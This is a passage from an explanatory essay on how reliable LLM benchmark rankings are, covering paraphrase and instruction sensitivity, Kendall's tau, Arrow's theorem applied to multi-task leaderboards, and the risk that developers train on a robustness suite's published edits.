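As with the SQuAD results, some of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different ability. Epoch notes that almost any test ranks GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same way. For its component analysis, Epoch also filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike.

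*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) studied 16 AI agent systems and found that a single component explained 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of the remaining task-level variance is noise, which averaging removes. But averaging also removes real differences in what each system can do, and these matter to a company that wants an agent for one particular job.

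Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. In the first case, the index should predict performance on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, but in the second it might not. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation.

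### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Rewording questions seems to affect rankings less than scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. They drew 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical mixture, five scored about the same and one scored lower. On average, models changed their answer at least once on 15–30% of the questions. Yet on every benchmark, ranking the models by original score gave a very similar order to ranking them by median score on the mixtures (Kendall's tau above 0.9).

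Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that change order. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 allows 28 of them to change, which is enough to completely reverse the order of the top eight models. Lunardi and colleagues don't report such a reversal, but a high tau can't rule one out. Their models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for paraphrasing to reorder them. The top eight were much closer together, all between 79% and 87%.

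A model ranking can be stable overall and still change often in small ways. In Brittlebench, a single edit often reordered six open models. Perlitz and colleagues saw the same pattern on HELM, where adjacent models often switched places when the questions changed, but models two places apart rarely did, even with a quarter of the usual computation. A buyer can use a ranking to rule out the bottom half of a list, but it is not a good reason to pay much more for the first-place model than for the second.

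Rankings also don't show how often a model fails. If rewording lowers one model from 90% to 60% and another from 80% to 50%, their order is unchanged, but neither is now fit to work unsupervised. Better paraphrases might also have produced a smaller drop in scores. Lunardi and colleagues defend the quality of their paraphrases by showing that models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. But an extra wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and a faulty one can easily raise it.

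A high consistency score can also be misleading. Among the smaller models, those that changed their answers least tended to be the least accurate. Six models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. They were probably choosing the same option number every time, which would make a model perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time.

Changing the instructions can alter model rankings more than rewording the questions does. In *State of What Art?* (2024), some pairs of equivalent instructions produced very different rankings. Chance contributes to the differences in the paper's examples, because they are the pairs that disagreed most and each instruction was tried on only 100 items. But an instruction appears with every item, so, like any shared format, it can shift a model's score on the whole test.

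### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tests vote and the models are candidates. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting then applies to leaderboards that use only the order on each test. With at least three models and three tests, no such rule can handle every possible set of results while meeting three conditions:

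- No single test dictates the ranking.
- A model that beats another on every test ranks above it.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.

The mean win rate breaks the last condition, as the extra versions of A showed. The theorem does not apply to a mean of scores, because the mean uses the scores themselves and not only their order, but the mean depends on how widely the scores on each test are spread.

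Zhang and Hardt calculated how replacing some of a test's labels with random ones affects leaderboards that use means. Like other label errors, the random labels shrink the gaps between models, but they keep the models' expected order on that test. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight. In the invented table, randomizing more than 80% of the long-passage labels would put C ahead of A.

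The researchers searched for the mixture of random labels that changed the overall ranking most, then compared that change with how much the tests originally disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, had a disagreement of 0.13, and at worst 12% of model pairs changed order. For the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 0.82 and 54%. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 across benchmarks that average their scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates, where the researchers added weaker models instead of random labels.

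These are worst cases, in which a test may keep as little as 1% of its labels. When every test kept at least half, the share of pairs that changed order on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The trade-off is also almost a matter of arithmetic, because the weights hardly matter if all the tests rank the models the same way. Still, the ranking from a robustness suite that covers many different behaviors will tend to depend on the weights, so the suite's makers should publish the separate scores, and users should check whether a reasonable change of weights would alter their choice. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of rankings for different languages and kinds of request as a compromise.

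### Training on the suite's own edits

If a suite's results influence sales, developers have a reason to train on its transformations. Training on misspelled text, for example, could make a model more useful by teaching it to read misspellings in general. But the model might learn only the patterns that the suite's software produces, and then its score would rise more than its robustness.

In older experiments, retraining on TextFlint's altered reviews helped some models, but BERT still failed on HANS sentence types that were left out of its extra training.

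Evidence about newer models is less direct. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed considerably at first, but became much more alike once every model had practiced the task before its test. Some of the original differences therefore seem to have come from how familiar each model was with the type of test. The experiment didn't use altered questions, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by training on a robustness suite.

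No one seems to have published a measurement of how much current commercial models gain from training on a suite's edits. A suite's makers could look for this gain by keeping some kinds of edit private. Suppose a new model loses 2 points on the published edits and 12 on the private ones. The private edits might just be harder, so the testers should also run models released before the suite. If those older models lose about the same amount on both sets, training on the published edits becomes the more likely explanation for the new model's gap.
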